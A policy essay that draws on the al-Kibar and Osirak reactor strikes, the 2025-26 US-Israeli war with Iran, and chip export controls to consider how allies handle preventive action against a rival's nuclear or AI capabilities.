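The Americans neither approved the strike nor tried to stop it. An official said in 2008 that Israel had not asked for a "green light" and the United States had not given one. The United States had shared intelligence about the reactor but, officials said, no targeting information. Israel could carry out the strike with its own aircraft and did not need American bases, votes or public approval, so Bush could disagree with Olmert without blocking the operation.

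Israel said nothing after the strike. According to The Daily Beast's report on Makovsky's article, Israeli security officials called this a "zone of denial", meaning that Assad could let the attack pass if nobody humiliated him in public. The Americans agreed to keep quiet too, although Cheney objected. They briefed 22 members of Congress in confidence and waited until April 2008 to tell the public, when they thought the risk of Syrian retaliation had receded. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018.

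Assad had his own reasons to keep quiet, since he had been legally obliged to declare the reactor and had not. Syria said that Israel had hit a non-nuclear military building, and in October 2007 it demolished and buried the ruins. The target was a single building in a remote canyon and held no nuclear fuel, so no radioactive cloud or ruined neighbourhood contradicted this account. Scheinmann (2017), in *Ten Years Ago, Israel Stopped Bashar al-Assad’s Syria from Becoming Another North Korea*, notes that the strike brought neither international condemnation nor significant retaliation.

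But secrecy delayed inspection of the site. Israel and the United States told the IAEA nothing until 2008, and the agency's inspectors arrived that June, after Syria had cleared the site. The disagreement may also have weakened the alliance. Bennett Ramberg, writing for Project Syndicate, argued that Bush's refusal gave Israel reason to doubt that it could rely on American force against Iran.

### What the inspectors found later

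The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Its size and layout matched the type of reactor at Yongbyon, and the river pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. Inspectors had also found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the agency thought this improbable. The agency regretted that force was used before it could establish the facts, and cautioned in a footnote that it is not possible to prove absolutely whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement.

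Much better evidence came after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors excavate al-Kibar, and in July 2026 it told the IAEA about a storage site unknown to the agency, where inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly in fuel rods. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that the agency listed a plant that made the fuel and a location connected with "planned reprocessing activities". American intelligence had lacked evidence of both in 2007.

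Israel was therefore right about the reactor. The case that it was for weapons is now stronger but still falls short of proof, and nineteen years after the strike, a president who demanded direct evidence of weapons work would still not have it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making material for weapons, but said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies proliferation, said that the full scope of the reprocessing project was still unknown (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). The IAEA's board nevertheless closed the case by consensus on 9 September 2026.

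Writing in the *Washington Post* with Eric Edelman, another former official, Abrams and Cohen (2011) said that Israel had eliminated the threat "for good". Israel had destroyed the reactor, but the uranium stayed in Syria, and in 2026 the two allies had to deal with what remained of the project. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Israel threatened to bomb a site where Assad's government had stored nuclear material, and grew suspicious when it detected movement nearby. Washington asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA, which reached an agreement with Syria. This approach was close to what Rice had proposed in 2007. It worked with a government that wanted to restore Syria's reputation, so its success is weak evidence of how Assad would have responded.

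### Osirak

Israel had bombed a reactor before, on 7 June 1981, when it destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was about to start operating. The Israeli government announced the strike the next day, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The announcement forced other governments to take a public position, which they never had to do over al-Kibar. They also had clearer grounds to object in 1981, because Iraq had declared Osirak to the IAEA and accepted inspections there.

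*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack set off a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed before. Saddam Hussein gave the scientists far more money and political support, and they turned to enriching uranium at hidden sites. The strike did hinder Iraq, because enrichment was slower and harder than making plutonium. But the programme surprised inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, and by then Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

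Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor. Silence about the strike may have helped by sparing Assad a public defeat he would have had to avenge, but other explanations seem at least as good. Syria was poorer than Iraq, depended on North Korea for the design, and was fighting a civil war from 2011.

### How an AI project would differ

A strike on an AI project would be harder to keep secret. A large data centre usually has customers, investors and a power company who would notice if it were destroyed, though sabotage that looked like a technical fault might go unnoticed. The owner would also have less reason than Assad to hide what had happened, because no treaty in force forbids training a powerful model. It could present itself as an innocent victim and ask its government to respond.

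A country with one big cluster of chips and no way to replace them might still lose years of work in a single strike, as Syria did. The leading AI powers have many data centres, and their most valuable product is easy to move. At two bytes per parameter (the numbers that training adjusts), a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. A saved copy of an unfinished training run is several times larger but still easy to send elsewhere. Destroying a data centre would therefore destroy chips and delay the work, but the developer could resume from its last saved copy wherever it found enough computing power. If the attack persuaded a government to pay for the project and move it to a secret site, the result might be closer to that of the Osirak strike than the al-Kibar one.

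Allies would probably also disagree more about the evidence. At al-Kibar, analysts could compare the building with a known reactor and rule out most peaceful uses. A data centre has many ordinary uses, and there is no known example of a dangerous superintelligence to compare with the model inside. Intelligence agencies might have high confidence that a rival was training a very large model but low confidence that it would be dangerous. An ally that demanded more proof could not count on a later inspection to supply it. There may also be no visible step, like the loading of fuel, from which either government could judge how long it could wait.

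## Iran in 2025 and 2026: strikes without allied agreement

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and nine days later President Donald Trump joined the attack by bombing Iran's nuclear sites, even though American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran was not building a weapon. President Bush had declined to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 because the agencies had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. In February 2026 the United States and Israel started a much larger war against Iran, which was still unresolved in December. They barely consulted their European allies beforehand, and several of those allies refused to let American forces use their bases.

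### A stockpile, but no known decision to build a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to 3% to 5% for power stations and about 90% for bombs. A 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China limited Iran to 3.67%. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year.

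By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to IAEA calculations reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Going from 60% to 90% is quick, because the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kg of 60% uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

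Both sides could cite the agency's findings. In May 2025 it reported that Iran had run a secret, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had never properly accounted for material at several undeclared sites. It also said it had no credible sign that such a programme was continuing. On 12 June its board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

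American and Israeli leaders disagreed about what Iran intended to do with the uranium. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. When Israel attacked in June, its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. Trump sided with Netanyahu and said he did not care what Gabbard had said.

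The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Iran could have been close to a bomb without having decided to build one. The Americans were judging a decision that Khamenei could have reversed quickly, and inspectors cannot verify a decision that a leader has not yet made. Israel doubted that it would get enough warning if he changed his mind. Governments may face the same difficulty with an AI laboratory that has the chips to train a dangerous system but has not decided to do so.

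### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks. It bombed nuclear sites, air defences and missile bases, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. But Israel had no bomb heavy enough to destroy Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain.

On 22 June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen of the largest bunker-busting bombs on the plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The bombers had flown from Missouri, so Trump did not have to ask an ally for an airfield. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

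Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in an early assessment, which leaked within days, that they had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

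These estimates partly measured different things. The damage to the plants was severe, but nobody could show that the bombs had destroyed the 440 kg of enriched uranium. A country that still had that material could finish enriching it with only a small number of working centrifuges, which would be easier to hide than a plant the size of Natanz.

### Inspectors leave and sanctions return

The IAEA also lost most of its access as a result of the strikes. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th, the day the bombing began. The inspectors have never seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left the country.

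Britain, France and Germany had taken no part in the strikes, but they had a milder way to put pressure on Iran. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 agreement allowed any participant to complain of a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not block this procedure, known as "snapback", because the sanctions would return without a vote and any other permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted.

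The three governments filed their complaint on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but Iran did not satisfy them. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China called their return legally void and said they would not comply, which reduced the sanctions' effect. Still, the procedure avoided a quarrel like the one over Iraq in 2002, when the Council threatened consequences without settling who could impose them, because the negotiators of 2015 had settled that question while they were still cooperating.

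### The attack of 28 February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026, with Oman mediating, while the United States assembled a large force in the region. On 27 February the Omani foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, said that Iran had agreed not to accumulate enriched uranium and that a deal was within reach. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next morning. The strikes killed Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Arab countries, and by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet from the Persian Gulf.

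Trump said he wanted to remove imminent threats to Americans, destroy Iran's missiles and navy, and make sure Iran never obtained a nuclear weapon. He also urged Iranians to take over their government. That made the war harder for allies to support, since a government might want to stop an Iranian bomb without wanting to help overthrow the Iranian state. It was also unclear at what point the campaign would count as a success.

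Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave another reason on 2 March. He said the United States had known that Israel was going to attack and had expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, so it struck first to limit its casualties. Trump contradicted him the next day, saying that he himself might have forced Israel's hand. If Rubio was right, the American strikes came closer to entrapment than anything RAND had found in the American record. They also stretched the idea of pre-emption, because the Iranian attack they were meant to prevent would have been a response to an attack by Israel.

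### How European governments responded

The speed and scale of the strikes surprised most European governments. Matthijs (2026), in *Europe's Disjointed Response to the U.S.–Israeli War With Iran*, writes that Washington acted with "little to no consultation" but expected to use its allies' bases and have their support.

In a joint statement on the day of the attack, Britain, France and Germany condemned Iran's attacks on other countries in the region, called for negotiations and said they had not taken part in the American and Israeli strikes. They neither endorsed nor condemned the strikes, probably because they could not have agreed to do either. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that military action outside international law endangered global stability, though he sent an aircraft carrier to protect French interests.

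Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, was more sympathetic. He argued that decades of sanctions and diplomacy had failed to restrain Iran, and said it was "not the moment to lecture our partners and allies". Germany did not join the attack, but Merz went to the White House that week and stayed quiet while Trump criticised other European leaders. This approach kept Germany on good terms with the United States at little military risk, but it also gave up a chance to object when an objection might still have had some influence.

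Poland, Romania, the Czech Republic and the Baltic states supported the operation, probably because they depend heavily on American protection. Most of them had also backed the United States over Iraq in 2003, probably for the same reason.

### Bases as a partial veto

Before the war, Keir Starmer's government refused an American request to use British bases. On 1 March it allowed their use, but only for strikes on Iranian missile sites. Later that month it also allowed strikes on sites used to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which confirmed Chatham House's doubts about the limit.

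British bases were attacked even though Britain stayed out of the first strikes. An Iranian drone hit a British base on Cyprus at about the time Starmer changed his policy, and Iran also attacked British bases in Iraq and the Indian Ocean.

Spain's refusal was firmer. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, barred American forces from using the shared bases at Rota and Morón for operations against Iran, and at the end of March Spain closed its airspace to aircraft involved in the war. Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, called the strikes inconsistent with international law, but Italy stayed politically close to the United States. Italy later refused to let American aircraft bound for the Middle East land at Sigonella, in Sicily, reportedly because the United States had not asked permission in advance. The Italian refusal may therefore have been as much about procedure as about the war.

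None of this stopped the war. In 2003 Turkey's refusal had kept an American division out of the invasion of Iraq, because a large army needs ports and roads. In 2026 the United States could run an air campaign from aircraft carriers, Israeli airfields and bases at home. The refusals meant longer flights and more refuelling, a burden that grows as a campaign goes on. A host government can veto some operations from its territory, and it therefore has more influence over a long war than over a surprise attack.

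The American request also became much harder for Britain to refuse once the war had begun. Before 28 February, Washington was asking Britain to help start a war. A day later, it could ask for help protecting people under missile attack, including some of the 300,000 British citizens in the region. A state that strikes without consulting its allies may therefore still get some of their help afterwards, but only if the target retaliates widely enough to frighten them.

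### The Gulf states and the Strait of Hormuz

Iran's Arab neighbours were the most exposed to Iranian retaliation. In January 2026 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they would not allow anyone to attack Iran from their territory or airspace. Iran attacked both countries anyway, along with other states that host American forces. Its strikes on Saudi Arabia damaged the Ras Tanura oil refinery and the American embassy in Riyadh.

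South Korea had been similarly exposed in 1994, but its objections mattered because American war plans depended on its army. The Gulf states had less influence because the United States and Israel could start the war without them. Once Iran attacked them, they had less reason to stay out, since they were already suffering the retaliation they had hoped to avoid. The Saudi air force secretly struck drone and missile sites inside Iran. Iran's attacks may have done more to bring its neighbours into the war than any American intelligence could have, though the Saudis' secrecy suggests they still had something to lose by joining openly.

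Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, and its closure raised prices even in countries that had opposed the attack. In mid-March Trump asked countries that bought Gulf oil, among them China, Japan, South Korea, France and Britain, to send warships to escort tankers. None agreed to do so while the fighting lasted. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said it was not Germany's war. Britain and France began planning a separate defensive mission for after the fighting.

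Trump complained that other countries depended on the strait but left the United States to protect it. The Europeans feared that escorting ships under fire would draw them into a war nobody had consulted them about. By July some were offering to help clear mines, although Iran resisted this. Iran wanted international recognition of its control over the strait and planned to charge ships a toll from mid-August, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

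The United States did much of the escorting. On 4 December CBS News' *Live Updates* relayed an American military statement that it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of oil. Countries that sent no warships still benefited from that oil, much as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would predict. But their theory is about allies who want the same protection from a common enemy, and many of the free riders here had not wanted the war that made the protection necessary.

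### Threats against reluctant allies

Trump threatened to "cut off all relations" with Spain, but Sánchez did not back down. The threat would have been hard to carry out in full, because Spain trades as part of the European Union, which could retaliate as a bloc against American tariffs on Spanish goods. The US Supreme Court had also recently struck down Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs.

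Press reports later in the spring described an internal Pentagon email listing ways to punish allies that had withheld bases or overflight rights. They included suspending Spain from NATO and reviewing American support for Britain's claim to the Falkland Islands. The email listed these only as options, and NATO's founding treaty has no procedure for suspending a member.

Spain kept its bases closed despite the threats of punishment, and Britain had begun to open its own before the email became public, so there is little sign that the threats changed any ally's policy. They could still affect the next dispute, because fear of punishment, like fear of abandonment, lowers an ally's belief threshold. In the longer run, allies may also try to depend less on the United States. Matthijs notes that European countries were raising defence spending and looking for other trading partners, though these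 efforts began before the war and will take years.

### The war in December 2026

After a truce in April, the United States and Iran reached an initial agreement in mid-June. Iran would, at a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium and reopen the strait, and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The agreement left the harder nuclear questions to later talks. At Doha on 1 July, negotiators were still discussing the strait, which the June agreement was supposed to have settled.

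The agreement soon collapsed. By 15 July American forces had resumed a naval blockade, struck dozens of military targets on the Iranian coast and repelled Iranian attacks across the Gulf, according to Ynet's *Trump warns of total destruction as Hormuz stays open* (2026). RFE/RL's *Trumps Says Strikes On Iran To Continue* reported that Trump said the air strikes would continue until he decided "it's enough".

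In September the two sides discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). In November, after his party did badly in the midterm elections, Trump gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

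By 21 November the talks had stalled over the uranium. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, would discuss the stockpile but not send it abroad. He asked what use an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later, and recalled that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June deal, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). The commitment problem also ran the other way here, because Iran, the weaker state, doubted the United States' promises. It had some reason to, since it had twice come under attack during negotiations.

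On 4 December Iran's top security official said that the country's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz were not negotiable. CBS News reported that the American blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels and that commercial tankers were still being attacked. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government. The same day an American F-16 went down near the strait, possibly because of friendly fire, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz under investigation* (2026).

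### The missing uranium

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the 440 kg of 60% enriched uranium is. The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, in September. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, although diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in tunnels that the United States and Israel had bombed.

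In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Speaking there the following month, Grossi asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered in November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. He was right that inspections had stopped because of the bombing, but the bombing does not explain why inspectors could visit only Bushehr more than a year later, unless Iran feared that their findings would help someone choose targets or had something to hide.

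The United States, Britain, France and Germany still agreed about inspections after disagreeing about the war. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November they jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let IAEA inspections resume. All four had worried about Iran's uranium for years. They had disagreed over whether to use force, and over an American decision that the Europeans had no part in.

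### The case for acting and the case against

Supporters of the war argued that Iran was unusually weak but would not stay that way. Israel had badly damaged Iran's ally Hezbollah in 2024, the friendly government in Syria had fallen that December, and the strikes of June 2025 had wrecked Iranian air defences. Large protests had shaken the regime in January 2026, before it suppressed them with great violence. But Iran was rebuilding its missile forces. Supporters reasoned that if war was likely eventually, it could be fought with fewer losses before Iran recovered.

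There was good evidence that Iran was weak, but a poor basis for expecting an easy war. In June 2025 Iran had answered the American strikes with one attack that it announced in advance. In 2026 it attacked across the region and closed the strait. The difference in the attackers' aims probably explains much of this. A government has reason to limit a war when it is losing its centrifuges, but much less to gain from restraint when its leader has just been killed and its enemies are calling for its overthrow.

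The claim that the nuclear window was closing was even weaker. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said a week before the war that Iran was probably a week away from having material for a bomb. But in March Gabbard told the Senate in written testimony that the 2025 strikes had destroyed Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it. Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned that month, saying that Iran had posed no imminent threat. The missing uranium and the uninspected plant at Isfahan were reasons for concern, but they do not show that Iran was about to build a bomb, let alone use one. The Omani mediator believed Iran was about to give up its stockpile.

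Opponents also warned that bombing would give Iran a stronger reason to want nuclear weapons, as the Osirak strike had done for Iraq. Khamenei had publicly ruled out nuclear weapons on religious grounds. Outsiders disputed how much that meant, but his successors may feel less bound by it. They can also see that nobody has bombed North Korea since it acquired nuclear weapons.

So far the evidence on this point is ambiguous. Iran's top security official still insists that the enriched uranium will stay in the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. A government that planned to build a bomb would take that position, but so would one that wanted to keep its best bargaining chip. Iran is not known to have built a weapon. Supporters of the strikes can credit the strikes for this, while opponents can argue that Iran never decided to build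 one. Inspectors could measure the stockpile before June 2025, but allies asked to support another attack would have much less evidence than they had then.

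## Chip export controls: preventive action by denying supplies

Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the clearest case so far of a coalition acting against another country's AI capability before it became a proven danger. The United States imposed them in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted related controls in 2023. American officials argued that advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces and that the United States should keep as large a lead in such technology as it could. They did not have to show that a Chinese laboratory was building something dangerous. Refusing to sell chips is also much less risky than bombing Iran, so a government needs less confidence in the danger before it will take part.

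### A supply chain that no country controls

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and most of the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them comes from South Korea. TSMC's factories depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. The Foundation for American Innovation, which campaigns for stricter controls, points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Older "immersion" machines use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing each layer several times, but this takes more steps and ruins more chips.

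Japan also makes some immersion machines, much of the world's equipment for coating and cleaning wafers, and most of the light-sensitive chemicals needed for lithography. American companies supply other essential tools and the software for designing chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes this dependence as mutual, since American technology relies on European, Japanese and South Korean equipment and materials, and those countries rely on American processors and models.

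The United States can stop Nvidia's direct sales to China without its allies, but that step alone would leave Chinese chipmakers with a large market and no foreign competition. They can supply that market only if they have the machines to make good chips, and the Foundation for American Innovation says China does not yet produce the critical machines at scale. The Dutch and Japanese controls on these machines therefore matter most for preventing China from replacing the chips the United States refuses to sell.

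### Three countries, three sets of rules

The United States imposed controls first, without an agreement with its partners. Its rules of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. They also barred Americans from supporting the production of advanced chips in China, so American toolmakers had to withdraw engineers from some Chinese factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the US Commerce Department's export control office, later revised the rules.

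In late January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed in talks with the Americans to introduce their own export controls. The three governments did not publish the agreement, and each acted under its own law.

| Country | In force | Main coverage | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022 | The most powerful AI chips; tools, parts and American staff for advanced Chinese factories | Slightly weaker chips; many tools made abroad |
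| Japan | July 2023 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, etching and lithography | Servicing of machines already in China; most materials |
| Netherlands | September 2023 | ASML's newer immersion machines and some other equipment | Older immersion machines, until 2024; servicing |

The Netherlands and Japan required exporters to apply for licences but did not name China as the target. They could therefore join the policy without publicly endorsing the American view of China, and could decide how strictly to apply the rules.

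Nvidia soon found a gap in the American rules. It sold China chips with slower chip-to-chip connections, which kept them just under the limits but still useful for training AI. BIS changed the limits in October 2023. Chinese factories, meanwhile, stocked up on equipment in the months before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect.

The longest-running dispute among the partners is about those machines. China has imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands, and they need constant servicing by ASML, according to the Vandenberg Coalition (2026), an American advocacy group. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories, including machines that it would now be illegal to sell to those factories. A ban on servicing would probably reduce Chinese output sooner than another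 ban on sales, because it would affect machines already in use. It would also require the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing equipment it had sold legally.

### Using American technology to compel partners

The United States can also control foreign goods without other governments' agreement. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over an item made abroad if the item is a direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory that relies on equipment derived from them. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC may need an American licence to make an AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, even if the customer designed the chip. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of the American supplies it depends on.

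Under a separate test, foreign-made goods usually fall outside American controls if American content makes up a small enough share of their value, but BIS set the permitted share at zero for some chipmaking equipment. In 2023 it used this rule to require American licences for some of ASML's older immersion machines.

The Dutch government responded by adding those machines to its own list in September 2024, so that ASML would apply for a licence in The Hague instead of Washington. In effect, it accepted a tighter restriction to regain control over ASML's exports. When BIS created further foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan because both had their own controls, but it did not exempt exports from South Korea or Taiwan.

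The threat worked, at least in part. Tom's Hardware reports that both countries tightened their controls in 2023 and 2024 after American pressure, though neither went as far as Washington wanted. As with the partners that joined the invasion of Iraq, their compliance is weak evidence that they shared the American view of the danger.

Pressure on a wider group of countries was less successful. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided countries into tiers with different access to American chips. Some allies, including Poland, were not in the top tier. After protests from industry and American partners and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

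### Washington bargains with its own controls

While pressing its partners to hold firm, the United States repeatedly loosened its own rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The restriction was meant to last "for the indefinite future" but lasted about three months. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, then said the United States had been using it as a bargaining tool in trade talks. The United States had agreed to lift certain export controls if China eased its restrictions on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

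In August Trump allowed Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to sell such chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". Critics objected that if the chips were a danger to national security, the government should not be selling permission to export them. In November 2025 the administration also suspended for a year a rule extending restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

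In December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters could send China at most half as many of a given chip as they had shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations in most other countries, so a company might get a licence for Shanghai but not for Kuala Lumpur.

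On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the AI chip licence records, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The United States had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, and some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

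Far fewer chips seem to have arrived, because Beijing did not want its companies to depend on them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November after China withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia said that month that it had sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products in the previous quarter but had stopped shipping them, and it did not give a reason.

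Washington has a reasonable case for bargaining with export controls, since China's control of rare earths was hurting American manufacturers. But a partner that has given up sales for security reasons will want to know whether those reasons still hold. If Washington may let China buy a better chip next year in return for a share of the revenue, the Netherlands has less reason to stop ASML from repairing old machines.

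### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department used export controls against an American AI developer on 12 June 2026. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

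The dispute was about evidence that outsiders could not examine. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which could help people find weaknesses in software. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government had not published a case that anyone could compare with the company's account.

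Because of the directive, allies that had done nothing wrong immediately lost access to Mythos. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was extending access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The administration also appeared to press OpenAI into limiting access to its newest model. Commerce authorised access for certain trusted partners and then, on 30 June, withdrew the directive altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert.

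The controls lasted eighteen days, but other governments learned that they could lose access to American AI overnight. Winter-Levy advises middle powers (states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI) to look for a point in the supply chain where others depend on them, so that Washington would hesitate to cut them off. The Netherlands and Japan already have this kind of leverage. If they follow this advice, they may become less willing to let Washington decide how they use that leverage.

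### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies have often been able to get around the chip controls by renting chips in another country. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies abroad and to their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), but this did not stop them from renting computing power from others.

A new rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre in the world if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies "significant" computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them, far fewer than frontier training needs but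 enough for many ordinary business uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports. In Malaysia, a local data centre company therefore faces a licence requirement that an American one does not, and the Malaysian government may see this more as industrial policy than as security.

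Washington has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence rules and blacklisting, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Even the American government does not seem united about the rule, since BIS (2026) made the unusual statement, when announcing it, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it.

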